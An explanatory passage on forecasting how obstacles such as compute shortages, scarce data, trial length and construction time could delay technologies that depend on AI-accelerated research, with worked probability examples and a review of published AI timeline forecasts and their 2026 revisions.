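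The delay to technologies further down the chain depends on how good AI has to be before it speeds up their field. Suppose the tenfold speed-up in the arrival-date model required a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success, and AI reached that milestone seven years late, in year 11 instead of year 4. The distant technology would arrive 6.3 years later. The nearer one would arrive 5.4 years later, because people would finish it without AI in year 10. If a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success were enough, that milestone would slip by two years and each technology would arrive 1.8 years later.

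### Four obstacles and four outputs

The table applies this reasoning to obstacles from every part of the chain. Each cell describes what happens to the date if the obstacle turns out worse than a forecaster expected.

| Obstacle | Mathematics and software | A medicine | A material | A fusion plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow compute growth | Slips most directly, because AI does most of the work. Harder problems slip furthest. | Slips if researchers still need to find a target. Hardly moves if the drug is already in trials. | Discovery slips. Durability tests and factory building take as long as before. | Slips little if construction sets the date, and a lot if simulation was going to replace a test reactor. |
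| Scarce biological data | No change, except for biological software. | Slips a lot, because AI picks more drugs that fail. | No change, except for medical materials. | No change. |
| Trial length | No change. | Slips by at least as much as the trials lengthen. | No change, except for implants. | No change. |
| Construction time | Slips later on, because data centres and chip factories take longer. | Slips only if the production plant isn't ready when regulators approve the drug. | Slips if the factory has to wait for the final material. | Slips by the full delay, once for each plant in the sequence. |

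Of the four obstacles, only slow compute growth affects AI in every field, so it is the most likely to delay many technologies at once. Scarce biological data has the same effect as a lower S, but only in medicine. With a tenfold speed-up in other fields and a fourfold one in biology, the distant technology in the first example would arrive in 7.6 years if it were software and in 13 years if it were a finding about disease.

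Lengthening a trial can delay the first successful drug by more than the time added to the trial. In the earlier example of a disease with few good candidates, a Phase II that took a year longer would delay the first success by about 3.4 years, because companies need an average of 3.43 groups of drugs and the extra year recurs with each group. An extra year in Phase III would delay it by only one year, since the next group doesn't wait for Phase III.

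Slow construction can delay a fusion plant in two ways. In the earlier 20-year example, if the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant each took nine years to build instead of six, the date would slip by six years. Slow construction of data centres and chip factories could also hold back the AI meant to improve the design. That would add a delay of at most four years, the full length of the design work, unless the developer had counted on simulation to replace the demonstration reactor. In that case, the developer would also have to build and test the reactor, which takes nine years at the original pace of construction.

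## Forecasting when an obstacle is uncertain

Nobody yet knows whether a shortage of chips, data or good judgement will seriously slow AI research, but forecasters still have to give dates for technologies that depend on that research. They can choose a sensible probability that each technology will arrive by a given date and still be badly wrong about how many do, because one obstacle could delay all of them.

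### Five technologies with one obstacle in common

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI research meets a serious obstacle. Five technologies each have a 60 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date if it doesn't, and a 10 per cent chance if it does. The overall chance for each one is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

If the five were independent, the chance that none arrived in time would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. Because they share the obstacle, it is

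0.7 × 0.4⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.18

| Technologies that arrive in time | If independent | With the shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18% |
| One or two | 54% | 34% |
| Three or four | 39% | 43% |
| All five | 2% | 5% |

An average of 2.25 technologies arrive in both cases, but the shared obstacle makes both extremes about three times as likely or more.

Proof that the obstacle exists would cut all five forecasts to 10 per cent, and proof that it doesn't would raise them all to 60 per cent. Weaker evidence should also change all five. Each 10-point rise in the probability of the obstacle lowers every forecast by 5 points. A forecaster who became convinced that AI research was running short of chips should therefore change the forecast for every technology that depends on AI research, not only the one for fusion.

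Whether one technology arrives on time is also evidence about the rest. If the first of the five is late, the chance that the obstacle exists rises from 30 to 49 per cent, and the chance that each of the others arrives on time falls from 45 to 35 per cent. If the first is on time, the chance for each of the others rises to 57 per cent.

A single average date can hide uncertainty about an obstacle. If a technology would arrive in 2035 without the obstacle and in 2050 with it, and the obstacle has a 30% chance of occurring, the average is mid-2039, which is wrong in both cases. A forecast that gives both dates and the chance of the obstacle is more useful and easier to revise.

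### Multiplying many steps

Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by listing many steps that must all succeed and multiplying chances that are each a little too low. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at below 1 per cent. The judges of the contest they wrote the paper for put it at between about 10 and 45 per cent.

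| Step | Chance if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Develop cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI, for example if it advises people to slow down | 90% |
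| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

The ten chances multiply to 0.4 per cent. The five technical steps alone give 1.1 per cent, so most of the pessimism is about technology rather than wars or regulation. The lowest chance, 16 per cent for running costs, comes from a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expect hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. They don't put the chance close to zero because they are very unsure how much computing AI would need compared with a brain.

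One objection to multiplying the steps' probabilities is that the steps are correlated, so success at one makes success at others more likely. Multiplying is still correct if each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded, but such estimates are hard to make. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to be easy, giving each of ten steps a 95 per cent chance of success, or hard, giving each a 25 per cent chance. Each step considered alone has a 60 per cent chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6 per cent, but the true chance that all ten succeed is 30 per cent. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so the correct estimates rise from 60 per cent for the first step to 80, 90 and 94 per cent for the next three.

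Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates for later steps already allow for earlier successes. They assume, for example, that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They add that success can also make later steps harder, because governments would be more likely to regulate AI, and rival countries more likely to go to war, if AI threatened jobs and military power. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes correlation always raises the overall probability, but it doesn't show that their adjustments were large enough.

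Small errors in the same direction can greatly change the combined probability. Halving the chance of failure at every step would raise it from 0.4 to 12 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that readers who substitute their own estimates will find it difficult to get above 10 per cent.

Another objection is that AI developers might find a way around a step. According to the paper, the steps are general and don't assume a particular algorithm or design. Its one firm assumption about the technology is that the AI will run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. If each of the five technical steps had a second route, independent of the first and just as likely to work, the total probability would rise to about 3.6 per cent, which is nine times the original estimate but still low.

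The 0.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence about when AI will speed up science, even if it is the right probability for the event it describes. An AI system could transform research without robots, and a company might pay far more than $25 an hour for an automated researcher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect stunning advances in AI by 2043. Running costs may also fall faster than their hardware forecast suggests, because more efficient software reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given ability.

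### Scenarios that arrive too early

Detailed scenarios can make a future seem closer than it is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story is useful for working out what might happen, even if that particular story is unlikely.

A story built by always choosing the most likely next event also tends to give too early a date. For example, a technology might require three steps in sequence, each with a 50 per cent chance of taking one year, a 30 per cent chance of taking two and a 20 per cent chance of taking five. The story would give each step one year and end after three. But the chance of finishing that soon is only 12.5 per cent, and the median is six years. Obstacles are a common reason for the longer delays, and this kind of story leaves most of them out.

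### Whether several limits arrive together

Todd argued in 2025 that AI will probably either become transformative by about 2030 or slow down. AI progress has depended on rapid growth in compute and the number of researchers. He expected both to keep growing until about 2028, after which shortages of money, power, chips and researchers would start to slow them, probably by 2032. To avoid a slowdown, AI would by then have to be good enough to help with research or earn enough to pay for further growth. He gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances, though he said his estimate for the faster one could vary between 30 and 80 per cent from day to day.

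If he is right, missing 2030 would delay transformative AI by much more than a few years. For example, if the chance of reaching it were 12 per cent a year for five years and 3 per cent a year after that, the chance of reaching it in the first five years would be 47 per cent. If it had not arrived by then, the chance over the next ten years would be only 26 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if the yearly chance had stayed at 12 per cent. Technologies that depend on the AI would all be delayed together.

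Todd's example may overstate the slowdown. He calculated that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50 per cent a year instead of tripling, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. That is about right if their combined growth is 50 per cent a year, but if each grows by 50 per cent, the advance would take about seven years.

By late 2026, AI had progressed faster than he expected. He projected time horizons of six hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The financial limit has also come closer. He expected a further tenfold increase in scale to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the annual profits of the companies paying for it. Spending has already reached that level, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

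There is weaker evidence that the limits will arrive at the same time. The estimated dates for reaching the limits on longer training runs, public text and capital spending range from 2027 to 2029, and companies can partly work around the text shortage. But chips, power plants and researchers all depend on funding, so if investors lost confidence, all three would become scarce together.

Todd also allows for outcomes between his fast and slow cases. AI could transform mathematics and software by 2030 without greatly speeding up biology, where experiments would still take time. The forecast for medicines could then be much closer to the slow case.

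### What forecasters assume about obstacles

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median forecast was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. These forecasts are low partly because the two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027.

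The participants also gave forecasts for a world in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Even then, both groups thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 unlikely, with median forecasts of 20.5 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters. They also agreed that the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

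The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects on the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median expert gave a chance of over 18 per cent and the median superforecaster less than 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI did not close the gap. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and human intervention. This suggests that forecasters could agree about AI research and still give very different dates for the technologies that depend on it. The study had only 18 participants, and METR calls the results suggestive.

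The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Each month it surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys cover AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, so they could show whether people who change their forecasts of when AI will advance also change their expectations for the rest of the economy.

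The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its reasoning in more detail. It uses three milestones:

- an automated coder, which a company would rather keep than its human software engineers
- a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers
- top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

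*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model changed its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. This change was larger than the one caused by new evidence, and most of it came from a different treatment of how AI speeds up AI research.

| Update | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster |
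| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | Two new methods, based on productivity and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median dates for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, as much as those for the automated coder. Arrival dates for medicines and materials would not all move by the same amount, and the date for a drug already in its final trial would not move at all. Neither the April nor the August update gives dates for such technologies.

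The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) allows for obstacles in several ways. Lifland moved his dates later to account for possible data shortages and mistakes in the model. Halstead cut the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. He also gave a 25 per cent chance to a six-month minimum between automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, to account for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. This is the same method as in the five-technology example, but the obstacle is mild. A 25 per cent chance of a delay lasting years would affect the later dates much more.

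Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because forecasts based on time horizons, productivity and revenue gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three methods feed into the same model and all depend on how fast effective compute grows. All three could be wrong if that growth slowed. The simplest productivity forecast shows how sensitive the dates are to the rate of progress. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months, or 42 if it doubled every ten months.

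### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts sharply. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, about 80 per cent of it due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, because 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

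The group then made several new forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending Anthropic's levels of research automation gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predicted dates later.

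The revision depends heavily on one uncertain report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold. That would not be very surprising, because Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

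The report is also weak evidence that no obstacle lies ahead. METR's finding of no significant bottleneck covers only the next 12 months, so it doesn't rule out a shortage that begins in 2028. According to Infobae, METR also said that it was not confident in this finding and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

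Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. But unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced after the November update, would barely change the forecast dates, but longer or wider pauses could change them more. If a milestone had a 60 per cent chance of being reached in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20 per cent chance with one, a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown would reduce the overall chance to 48 per cent.

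### Evidence that could reveal an obstacle

Good test results may be weak evidence about whether an obstacle exists, because AI could keep improving at short, easily checked tasks either way. A forecaster might initially put the chance of an obstacle at 30 per cent. If a high benchmark score were 90 per cent likely without the obstacle and 80 per cent likely with it, a high score would lower that estimate only to 28 per cent. If success at an open-ended research project were 60 per cent likely without the obstacle and 15 per cent likely with it, a success would lower the estimate from 30 to about 10 per cent.

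This may be why forecasters' recent accuracy hasn't settled the argument about when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected it by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, lists signs that could distinguish fast AI progress from slow. They include continued rapid growth in spending on data centres, agents that can work for long periods in open environments, and progress on tasks that require judgement because they have no clear right answer. Spending has kept growing rapidly, and coding agents now do much of the work at some AI companies. Progress on judgement is less certain, since AI systems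 tested in 2026 still did poorly at open-ended research and at designing evaluations. If newer models passed such tests, forecasters would have good reason to expect every technology that depends on automated research sooner, but not to expect the trials and construction that follow the research to go faster.
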